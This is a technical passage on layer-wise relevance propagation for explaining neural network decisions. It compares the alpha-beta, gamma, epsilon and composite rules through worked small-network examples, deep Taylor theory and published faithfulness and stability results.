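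Bach and colleagues defend the fixed ratio by noting that a ReLU neuron fires only when its total input is positive. $N_j$ must therefore be smaller than $P_j$ in an active neuron, which justifies a ratio below 1 but not any particular value, such as one half.

### Following the signs through two layers

The small network from the previous section has the input $x = (1, 2, 1)$, the hidden neurons $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3) = 2$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 2$, and the score $f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 2$.

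Under alpha1-beta0, the output neuron passes its whole relevance of 2 to $h_1$, its only positive contributor. The positive contributions to $h_1$ are 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so these inputs receive a third and two thirds of the relevance. The result is $(2/3, 4/3, 0)$. The neuron $h_2$ has no effect on this result, although it lowered the score by 2.

Under alpha2-beta1, $h_1$ receives $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $h_2$ receives $-1 \times 2 = -2$. These are also the LRP-0 values, because the output neuron happens to have $P = 4$ and $N = 2$. The two rules give different values one layer down, where both hidden neurons have $P = 3$ and $N = 1$.

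| | to $x_1$ | to $x_2$ | to $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from $h_1$ (relevance 4) | 8/3 | 16/3 | −4 | 4 |
| Messages from $h_2$ (relevance −2) | 2 | −8/3 | −4/3 | −2 |
| Relevance of the input | 14/3 | 8/3 | −16/3 | 2 |

As under LRP-0, $h_2$ sends a positive message to $x_1$, which suppressed it, and negative messages to the inputs that activated it. The contribution of $x_1$ falls in the negative group, so its message is $-\beta \times (-2) = 2$.

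In a deeper network, a path from the output to a pixel is positive if it contains an even number of negative contributions and negative if it contains an odd number. A pixel's relevance is the sum over all its paths, so a pixel with relevance near zero may have strong positive and negative paths that cancel out.

### A random walk and a game

The fractions in alpha1-beta0 are never negative and add up to 1 for each neuron, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at the output and steps down one layer at a time, moving from neuron $j$ to input $i$ with probability $z_{ij}^+/P_j$. In the small network, it always goes to $h_1$, and from there to $x_1$ with probability 1/3 and to $x_2$ with probability 2/3. Multiplying these probabilities by the score of 2 gives the relevances above.

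Samek and colleagues show that excitation backpropagation, an attribution method from 2016, is the same as the alpha1-beta0 rule when all activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. The alpha1-beta0 rule is also called the z-plus rule and can be derived from a Taylor expansion of each neuron. Because it propagates only positive contributions, it cannot show evidence against a class. Critics connect this limitation with a loss of information about the class.

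*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends the random walk to the whole alpha-beta family by adding an opponent. The two players move backward through the network, and the turn changes only when a move crosses a negative weight. At equilibrium, a neuron's relevance is the score times the difference between the weight of the paths that arrive on the first player's turn and the weight of those that arrive on the opponent's. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much steps across positive and negative weights count. The route from the output through $h_2$ to $x_1$ crosses two negative weights, so the turn changes twice and the message is positive.

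The derivation is exact for ReLU networks, and it gives the general rule a mathematical model that previously existed only for alpha1-beta0. It does not determine which values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to use. The authors note that other games could represent the same networks.

### What negative relevance means

Negative relevance marks a pixel whose paths through the network, on balance, counted against the class. Bach and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with LRP-0. They computed the heatmap of a 3 for the class "8", then inverted pixels, starting with those that had the most negative relevance. If those pixels were evidence against an 8, inverting them should have made the image look more like an 8. At an intermediate number of changes, the network did identify the 3s as 8s. Turning 4s into 9s worked less well, as the score for "9" rose only moderately and the altered digits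 looked like a noisy blob on a stick. Both tests support reading negative relevance under LRP-0 as evidence against the class, but they do not test the sizes of the relevances that the alpha-beta rule assigns.

Those sizes do not predict how the score changes when a pixel changes. In the small network, setting $x_3$ to zero raises the score from 2 to 5. LRP-0 gives this input a relevance of −3, which matches the rise, but alpha2-beta1 gives it −16/3 and alpha1-beta0 gives it 0. A pixel with zero relevance under alpha1-beta0 may therefore still have influenced the score. A heatmap made with this setting can also lack blue even when there is evidence against the class, because the setting never assigns negative relevance when the class score is positive.

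Evidence against one class is not necessarily evidence for another. The backward pass starts from a single class score, and a pixel that lowers the score for "cat" may lower the score for "dog" just as much.

A further limit is that relevance depends on how a network carries out a calculation, and not only on the result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) recalls a counterexample from 2017 in which two networks computed the same function with their ReLUs arranged differently, and LRP explained them differently. The alpha-beta rule is open to this problem even in very small networks. Let the first network compute

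$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

and the second

$$f = \text{ReLU}(2x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The two networks always give the same output, and swapping the inputs does not change it. At $x = (1, 1)$ the score is 2, and LRP-0 assigns 1 to each input in both networks. The alpha-beta rule also gives $(1, 1)$ for the first network if neurons with a single input pass relevance on unchanged and positive contributions share it in proportion to their size. For the second network, alpha1-beta0 ignores the subtracted neuron and gives $(4/3, 2/3)$. Alpha2-beta1 sends 8/3 to $x_1$ along one path and −2 along the other, and it sends 4/3 to $x_2$, so the result is $(2/3, 4/3)$. The two settings rank the inputs in opposite orders, although the function treats both inputs the same.

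### Neurons without negative input

The proof of conservation assumes that every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the software drops that term, the neuron passes on $\alpha R_j$ with nothing subtracted, so under alpha2-beta1 its relevance doubles.

Neurons with no negative input are common. For example, average pooling after a ReLU only adds up non-negative numbers. Three such layers would multiply the total relevance by eight under alpha2-beta1 without a correction. *Playing the Network Backward* writes the rule with a small constant in both denominators, as many implementations do. This prevents division by zero, but the negative share is still missing. The simplest correction is to use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ for the affected neuron. *Value bounds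 and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* mentions rescaling as a general way to restore conservation.

The correction can change more than the total. If $x_3$ in the small network is 0 instead of 1, then $h_1$ has no negative input, $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and the score is 5. The output neuron passes relevance of 10 to $h_1$ and −5 to $h_2$.

| Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
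|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha2-beta1, uncorrected | 11.7 | 3.3 | 0 | 15 |
| alpha2-beta1, corrected at $h_1$ | 8.3 | −3.3 | 0 | 5 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The corrected version conserves relevance but gives $x_2$ the wrong sign. Setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the score from 5 to 2, so this input supports the class. The error starts at the output neuron, where the negative contribution is only a sixth as large as the positive one. Alpha2-beta1 treats it as half as large, which gives $h_2$ a relevance of −5 instead of −1 under LRP-0.

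A very small negative contribution causes the opposite problem. If $x_3$ is 0.01, it is the only input that lowers $h_1$, so it receives the entire negative share. Its relevance jumps from 0 to about −10, compared with −0.03 under LRP-0. The alpha-beta rule bounds each message, but its output can still change abruptly when the first negative contribution appears.

### Rules that keep some of the neuron's balance

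The gamma rule avoids this jump. It multiplies the positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ and then divides as LRP-0 does:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\,R_j.$$

In terms of the alpha-beta formula, again counting the bias in $P_j$ or $N_j$, each neuron has the weights

$$\alpha_j = \frac{(1+\gamma)P_j}{(1+\gamma)P_j - N_j}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{N_j}{(1+\gamma)P_j - N_j}.$$

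At $\gamma = 0$, these are the LRP-0 weights. As $\gamma$ grows, $\alpha_j$ approaches 1 and $\beta_j$ approaches 0, so the rule approaches alpha1-beta0. At intermediate values of $\gamma$, a neuron with little negative input still passes on little negative relevance. In an active ReLU neuron, $N_j$ is smaller than $P_j$, so $\beta_j$ stays below $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the negative share therefore never exceeds that of alpha2-beta1.

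For the original input $(1, 2, 1)$, the four rules give:

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha2-beta1 | 4.67 | 2.67 | −5.33 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

Each of the four rows sums to 2. The first two rules rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ because they give full weight to the route by which $x_1$ suppresses $h_2$. The gamma rule reduces that route's weight and alpha1-beta0 removes the route, so both rank $x_2$ first. Pixel flipping would therefore distinguish the first two rules from the last two at this point.

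*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* warns that the gamma rule's denominator can still come close to zero if $\gamma$ is too small. This can happen when a neuron's negative input exceeds its positive input, for instance when only the bias keeps the neuron active and the software leaves the bias out.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went the other way and let $\beta$ itself follow the forward pass. They set the rule's ratio of negative to positive relevance equal to the neuron's own ratio of inputs:

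$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta} = \frac{N_j}{P_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{N_j}{P_j - N_j}.$$

This is the LRP-0 weight again, and it grows without limit as the inputs cancel, so they capped $\beta$ at 3. The adaptive rule therefore matches LRP-0 for neurons whose negative input is at most three quarters of their positive input, and uses $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$ for active neurons closer to cancellation. For the neuron with contributions of 3, 1 and −3.9, the messages are 3, 1 and −3 instead of 30, 10 and −39. (The solution printed in their supplement has $P_j + N_j$ in the denominator. This looks like a sign slip, since $\beta$ would then always be below 1 and the cap would never apply.)

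Binder and colleagues used the adaptive rule in faithfulness tests that replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred versions. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colour statistics, so the altered patches stand out less than random ones. Their derivation shows that the two original rules differ little, because LRP-0 with a ceiling on its weights is close to a stabilised alpha-beta rule.

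### How heatmaps change with beta

In their 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues compared three settings on photographs of a rooster, a black widow spider, a tabby cat and an espresso cup. The epsilon rule with a constant of 0.01 gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance. A constant of 100 gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. The third setting, alpha2-beta1, gave mostly positive heatmaps, which they attribute to the one-to-two ratio of negative to positive messages.

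That explanation is incomplete because the ratio applies to one neuron's messages, not to the whole heatmap. In the small network, the negative relevance at the inputs is already 73% as large as the positive. If messages of opposite sign never cancelled, the ratio would rise from 1/2 after one layer to 4/5 after two and 13/14 after three. A deep network's heatmap can stay mostly positive only because messages of opposite sign cancel at neurons shared by many paths.

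In 2016, Samek and colleagues recommended alpha2-beta1 because it produces sharp heatmaps and can show contradicting evidence. They added that no single LRP rule suits every model and dataset equally well.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) came to prefer the other setting in a medical study, *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*. They trained a network on 969 brain scans from 344 people to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and it classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They then computed heatmaps of the evidence for Alzheimer's with $\beta$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

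The average heatmaps looked similar but became sparser as $\beta$ rose. Böhle and colleagues attribute this to healthy tissue. A neuron in a higher layer receives input from a large part of the brain, and healthy-looking areas in that part lower its response. With $\beta$ above zero, the backward pass subtracts relevance for those areas, and some of the subtraction falls on damaged tissue next to them. This could hide small damaged structures surrounded by healthy tissue, which are typical of the disease's early stage, so the study used alpha1-beta0 for its main results.

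The choice of $\beta$ also affected which brain regions ranked highest. The top ten regions overlapped most between settings when the researchers summed relevance over each region, and somewhat less when they divided that sum by the region's size. The top ten were unstable when the researchers used the ratio of a patient's relevance to the healthy average. In sparse heatmaps, healthy people have almost no relevance in some regions, and dividing by a number close to zero inflates the ratio.

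As a check against anatomy, the researchers compared relevance in the hippocampus with its volume, since Alzheimer's shrinks it. Among correctly classified patients, a smaller hippocampus went with more relevance:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with volume | −0.560 | −0.562 | −0.525 | −0.457 | −0.361 |

Böhle and colleagues read the weaker correlation at higher $\beta$ as support for values near zero. Alpha1-beta0 does agree better with hippocampal volume, a known marker of the disease, but this does not establish that it describes the network better, because the network may weigh the hippocampus against other regions in ways that volume does not capture. The correlation also does not weaken between $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so the result is stronger evidence against large values of $\beta$ than for zero.

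### Bounds that do not depend on the weights

The absolute values of each neuron's messages sum to at most $(\alpha + \beta)|R_j| = (1 + 2\beta)|R_j|$, so the total absolute relevance can grow by a factor of at most $1 + 2\beta$ per layer. Under alpha2-beta1 the factor is 3. In the small network, the total rises from 2 at the output to the maximum of 6 in the hidden layer, but cancellation at the inputs limits it to 12.7 rather than the maximum of 18. Under alpha1-beta0 the factor is 1, so the total cannot grow.

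*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* proves separate limits for the two signs. If the backward pass starts with a relevance of 1, then after $t$ layers

$$\sum_{R_i > 0} R_i \le 2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t, \qquad \sum_{R_i < 0} R_i \ge -2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$$

for $\beta > 0$. For $\beta = 0$ there is no negative relevance, and the total stays between 0 and 1.

None of these limits depends on the network's weights, because the alpha-beta fractions compare each contribution only with others in the same group, so any common factor cancels. The corresponding limit for the gradient is proportional to the product of the weight norms of all layers, so doubling the weights in each of 16 layers multiplies it by 65,536.

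The limits matter for anyone who averages heatmaps. Researchers do this in medical imaging, for example, where they may run a network on many recoloured copies of one scan, and in methods that smooth a heatmap by adding noise to the image. If each relevance lies in a range of width $w$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, guarantees that

$$m = \frac{w^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

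copies bring the average within $t$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For any method, the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Only the width differs, and for the alpha-beta rule in a network of $n$ layers it is $w = 1$ at $\beta = 0$ and $w = 2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1}$ above it.

These figures are weak guarantees in practice. With alpha2-beta1 and 16 layers, the width is about 3.2 billion. With alpha1-beta0, 185 copies guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, but a total relevance of 1 spread over an image of 224 by 224 pixels averages only 0.00002 per pixel. The proofs explain why large weights cannot make the alpha-beta rule explode, but experiments are needed to determine how stable its averages are in practice.

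### Averages on 1,000 photographs

The same paper reports such an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and one transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image, the researchers made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 copies, altered either by random noise or by changes in brightness, contrast and colour. They averaged the heatmaps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages, which should be small for a stable method.

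The table shows the median distance for the squared gradient divided by the median distance for LRP. Each range covers both kinds of alteration and all three set sizes. A value above 1 favours LRP.

| Network | alpha1-beta0, raw | alpha2-beta1, raw | alpha1-beta0, normalised | alpha2-beta1, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 447–1,796 | 69–279 | 2.1–3.1 | 0.9–1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2,378–7,671 | 726–2,337 | 2.8–4.9 | 1.1–1.9 |
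| Swin-V2-Tiny | 14,156–78,109 | 1,945–10,678 | 3.3–5.1 | 1.5–2.2 |

The raw ratios are very large, but much of the difference arises because conservation fixes the total of an LRP heatmap and gradients have no fixed scale. The researchers repeated the comparison after dividing each average by its length, which leaves only the pattern of the heatmap. The advantage of alpha1-beta0 shrank to a factor of two to five, and that of alpha2-beta1 nearly vanished on ResNet-50. On EfficientNet, alpha2-beta1 was slightly less stable than gradient times input under changes to brightness and colour. The theory covers only the raw comparison, so there is no theoretical proof yet for the advantage that remains after normalisation.

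The gamma rule did worse on the transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. With $\gamma$ at 100 or 1,000, its normalised averages lay two to three times further apart than those of the squared gradient. The rule approaches alpha1-beta0 as $\gamma$ grows, but evidently 1,000 was still far from that limit for some images.

### Too much beta, too little gamma

Stability does not show that a heatmap is right, since a method that always returned the same picture would be perfectly stable. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* adds a pixel-flipping test of faithfulness. On 1,000 ImageNet images and the same three networks, faithfulness worsened when $\beta$ was too high and when $\gamma$ was too low, both of which give more weight to negative contributions. The result fits the fixed ratio, under which a high $\beta$ magnifies small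 negative inputs at every layer.

The point at which $\gamma$ is too low varies widely. For Swin-V2-Tiny, the supplement shows that $\gamma = 10$ is a poor choice and 1,000 is suitable. *Playing the Network Backward* searched over settings for another transformer, ViT-B/16, and selected $\gamma = 2$. The two works used different networks and criteria, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do support Nyiri and Gibaru's complaint that the adjustable LRP rules need tuning for each dataset.

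*Playing the Network Backward* also tested alpha2-beta1, its default, on 565 ImageNet images with the same transformer:

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| alpha2-beta1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| gamma rule, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |

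Localisation measures how well the heatmap matches the object's outline, and the pixel-flipping figure covers the first 20% of changes. *Playing the Network Backward* found alpha2-beta1 the least sensitive method in its main comparison, but the gamma rule did better on localisation and pixel flipping. The comparison somewhat favours the gamma rule, because the researchers chose its settings for good localisation on separate images but left alpha2-beta1 at its default. When they modified the alpha-beta rule to concentrate relevance on the strongest paths, localisation rose to 0.711, the best in the test, but pixel flipping worsened to 7.48 and sensitivity rose to 0.729.

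## The theory behind the rules and how they are combined across layers

Many rules satisfy conservation, and Bach and colleagues chose among them largely by experience. Later in 2015, several of the same researchers derived one member of the alpha-beta family, alpha1-beta0, from standard calculus. On the basis of that theory, they recommended the rule for every layer above the pixels. Most current users of LRP instead apply different rules to different layers.

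### Expanding each neuron around a root point

A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, first applied it to the whole network. Suppose $\tilde{x}$ is an image similar to $x$ whose score is zero, which they call a root point. Then

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p),$$

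and each term is the relevance of one pixel. The ideal root point would be the same photograph with only the object removed. Their illustration blurs out a building and leaves the trees and sky alone.

Such an image is hard to find. The search must be repeated for every photograph, and it may get stuck. It may also end at an image imperceptibly different from the original. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists this last problem among the reasons for not expanding the whole network at once.

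Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron as a function of the activations $a_i$ below it, so it needs an assumption about the shape of that function. If the layer above has already used alpha1-beta0, then

$$R_j = c_j a_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\,R_k,$$

where $w^+ = \max(w, 0)$. The factor $c_j$ changes only weakly with the activations just below, so Montavon and colleagues treat it as a constant. The relevance then behaves like a rescaled ReLU neuron:

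$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

A root point of this function is any set of activations that brings the total to exactly zero. Starting from the actual activations and moving in some direction $v$, so that $\tilde{a}_i = a_i - t v_i$, the total reaches zero at $t = z_j / \sum_i w_{ij} v_i$. The first-order terms are then

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j w_{ij} (a_i - \tilde{a}_i) = \frac{w_{ij} v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j} v_{i'}}\,R_j.$$

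The direction determines the rule. Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative, so the root point should not contain negative values either. Montavon and colleagues reduce only the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their values, which means $v_i = a_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. At the end of this path those inputs are all zero, and only inputs that lower the total remain. If the bias is zero or negative, the total cannot be positive there, so the path must have crossed zero on the way. Putting this direction into the formula gives

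$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j,$$

which is alpha1-beta0.

In the small network, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ equals 2 at the input $(1, 2, 1)$ and receives all the relevance, which is also 2. Reducing $x_1$ and $x_2$ by two thirds gives the root point $(1/3, 2/3, 1)$, where $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ is zero. The reductions, 2/3 and 4/3, are the relevances that alpha1-beta0 gave in the previous section. This point is a root of $h_1$ but not of the whole network, because the other hidden neuron still has the value 4/3 there and the class score is −4/3.

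Real networks also have positive biases, which the derivation forbids. Montavon and colleagues let these absorb part of the relevance.

### Rules for the pixels

The pixel layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after the usual rescaling, and because a pixel with value zero would otherwise never receive any relevance. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root point lies straight along the weights, $v_i = w_{ij}$, and the result is the w-squared rule:

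$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j.$$

The fractions here do not depend on the image at all. Only $R_j$ does.

If each pixel has a lowest possible value $l_i \le 0$ and a highest $h_i \ge 0$, one can move the pixels with positive weights toward their lowest value and those with negative weights toward their highest. This gives the bounded-input rule,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\,R_j,$$

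where $w^- = \min(w, 0)$. The numerator is never negative, so a neuron with positive relevance sends only positive messages to the pixels.

Montavon and colleagues compared the w-squared and bounded-input rules on a one-layer network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Both rules put most of the relevance on the target digit. The w-squared heatmaps were blurred and did not line up well with the strokes, as expected from fractions that do not depend on the image. The bounded-input heatmaps were also blurred, but they lined up with the strokes and covered the whole digit.

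On photographs, they used the bounded-input rule in the first layer and alpha1-beta0 in all other layers, for CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and the deeper GoogleNet. The heatmaps for the two networks looked alike. Alpha2-beta1 did well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and much negative relevance on the digits. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues likewise call alpha1-beta0 the more stable setting on GoogleNet. The 2015 comparison was by eye, though, and it also showed advantages of the older LRP rules, whose heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

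### Too many root points

The same formula yields other rules as well. For $h_1$ with its relevance of 2, five rules correspond to five root points:

| Rule | Root point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| alpha1-beta0 | (0.33, 0.67, 1) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| alpha2-beta1 | (−0.33, −0.67, −1) | 1.33 | 2.67 | −2 |
| w-squared | (0.33, 1.33, 1.67) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
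| bounded-input, range 0 to 2 | (0.5, 1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total is zero at each of these points, and every row adds up to 2. The requirement that activations stay non-negative is a reason against alpha2-beta1, because without a bias, its root point contains negative activations whenever the neuron's negative input is less than half its positive input. But the requirement does not single out alpha1-beta0. The point $(1, 2, 3)$ is also a non-negative root, and it assigns the entire relevance of 2 to $x_3$, the only input that lowered the neuron's output. If no weight is zero, any shares $s_i$ that add up to 1 can be produced by choosing the root $\tilde{a}_i = a_i - s_i z_j / w_{ij}$.

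Requiring the nearest root does not justify alpha1-beta0 either. In this example, the nearest root is the w-squared point, which is also non-negative and gives $x_3$ as much relevance as $x_1$. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the root used to derive alpha1-beta0 is the nearest only along the chosen path, not in the whole input domain.

Sixt and Landgraf base an objection to the whole theory on this freedom. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region of the network as the input, where the same neurons are active. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which the root point may lie. In deep networks, linear regions can be tiny because their number may grow exponentially with depth.

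Within a region, if the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the relevances become the gradient times $(x - \tilde{x})$. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input, the noisy method that the theory was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do for alpha1-beta0, the relevance of a lower layer contains an extra term for that movement. The theory hardly restricts how the root points move, so the extra term and the resulting explanation can take almost any value.

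They also checked whether the usual rules keep root points in the same region as the input. In a randomly initialised network of three layers with ten neurons each, they computed the root points for 1,000 inputs and compared the gradients there with the gradients at the inputs. Every rule they tried produced some root points in a different region, and some of these points left the network's output unchanged. This shows that the rules do not guarantee what the derivation assumes, but the network was tiny and untrained, so the experiment gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

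The objection removes a reason for trusting alpha1-beta0, but only experiments can show how well the rule explains. Later work still uses the framework, but more modestly. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses it to linearise one transformer operation at a time and takes the reference point to be constant. This avoids the arbitrary extra term, but by the argument above it also keeps the result close to gradient times input.

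### Why one rule for every layer works poorly

The derivation of alpha1-beta0 strictly requires the same rule in the layer above, since otherwise $c_j$ may not be positive. The theory thus leads to one rule for all layers except the first. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes how users moved away from a single rule, at first simply because mixed rules gave better-looking heatmaps.

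Using LRP-0 in every layer gives gradient times input, which is noisy. In older image networks, if the alpha-beta rule is used in every layer, heatmaps for different classes tend to mark the same objects. The layers near the output of these networks are fully connected, so each neuron there receives input from the entire image, and the rule passes relevance to whatever activated the neuron.

The rule can also reverse signs at the output, because class scores do not pass through a ReLU and may be negative. Suppose a class has contributions of 1 and −3, so its score is −2. LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 1 and −3. Alpha2-beta1 assigns −4 to the positive contribution and 2 to the negative one, and this error propagates to every layer below.

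A composite gives each part of the network a rule that suits it:

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers at the top | LRP-0, or epsilon with a small constant | keeps the signs and the link to the chosen class |
| Convolutional layers | alpha1-beta0 or alpha2-beta1 | avoids the noise of the gradient |
| First layer or layers | flat or bounded-input rule | handles pixel values that are zero or negative |

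The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all inputs in its window. In a first layer with windows of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, each input gets 1/27 of the neuron's relevance. The rule would be useless in a fully connected layer because it would spread the relevance evenly over all the layer's inputs. Applying it to more of the convolutional layers makes the heatmap coarser, and applying it to all of them leaves only a rough patch over the object.

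Other composites use the gamma rule. None of these composites follows from a theorem, and Sixt and Landgraf complain that the published reasons for them are vague and leave the choice to the user.

### What the comparisons found

Sarpong and Commey write that composites are empirically more faithful than any single rule. In the best-known comparison, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured $\mu$, the share of positive relevance that falls inside a box people had drawn around the object, rather than faithfulness. Because a large box contains a lot of relevance by chance, they also report $\mu_w$, which is $\mu$ multiplied by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. If relevance is spread evenly over the image, $\mu_w = 1$.

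The researchers used CaffeNet on about 10,000 pictures from Pascal VOC, whose images often show several kinds of object. They used the deeper VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The measure makes sense only if the networks rely on the object. To check this, the researchers first covered either the object or the background with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did.

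| Rules | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
| alpha1-beta0 throughout | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| alpha2-beta1 throughout | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| Composite, alpha1-beta0 | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha1-beta0 and flat | 2.60 | 0.535 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha2-beta1 | 2.48 | 0.504 | 1.80 | 0.693 |
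| Composite, alpha2-beta1 and flat | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |

On Pascal VOC, every composite beat every single rule. A rule that marks all objects in the picture does badly there because only one of them belongs to the class. ImageNet labels one class per image, so this fault lowers scores less, and the composites' advantage there is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. By the plain share $\mu$, three of the four composites did worse than using either alpha-beta setting throughout. The composites' advantage appears mainly for small objects, to which $\mu_w$ gives more weight. Only the composite of alpha2-beta1 with the flat rule came out ahead on both measures.

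Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues provide better evidence on faithfulness in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, which also tests the effect of merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers. Using up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, they blurred image regions in order of relevance and computed the average drop in the class score. A larger drop is better. Each cell gives the result before and after merging.

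| Network | alpha1-beta0 throughout | alpha1-beta0, epsilon at the top | alpha2-beta1, epsilon at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

Switching only the top layers to the epsilon rule improved faithfulness on all four networks, but after merging the gain was only 0.01 to 0.03. On DenseNet, whose layers feed into many later ones, merging mattered far more than the choice of rule. Copying settings is risky, since on EfficientNet merging improved the composite with alpha1-beta0 but badly hurt the one with alpha2-beta1.

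Pahde and colleagues then searched for good gamma-rule settings on VGG-13. They divided the network into early, middle and late convolutional layers and the fully connected top, and tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each group, with and without merging, for a total of 2,592 combinations. High values in the early layers improved faithfulness, localisation and sparseness. Since a high $\gamma$ comes close to alpha1-beta0, this supports the usual composite in the lower part of the network. The early layers also largely determined how much a heatmap changed under small changes to the image, while the setting at the top most affected how much it changed with the class. The best combination was different for each measure, so users can tune LRP for a stated purpose but cannot find one setting that is best for all of them.

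### Skip connections

ResNets add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. The input reaches the next block by two routes, a skip connection and the block itself, so the backward pass has to divide the relevance between them. Suppose the skip connection contributes 3 to a neuron and the block contributes −1, and their sum, 2, has a relevance of 2.

| Treatment | Skip connection (3) | Block (−1) |
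|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 |
| Split by absolute size | 1.5 | 0.5 |

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, by Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, uses the split by absolute size, with the z-plus rule in the other layers. The split conserves relevance and prevents it from exploding, but it gives the block positive relevance even when the block lowers the value, a fault that Bach and colleagues had pointed out for linear classifiers.

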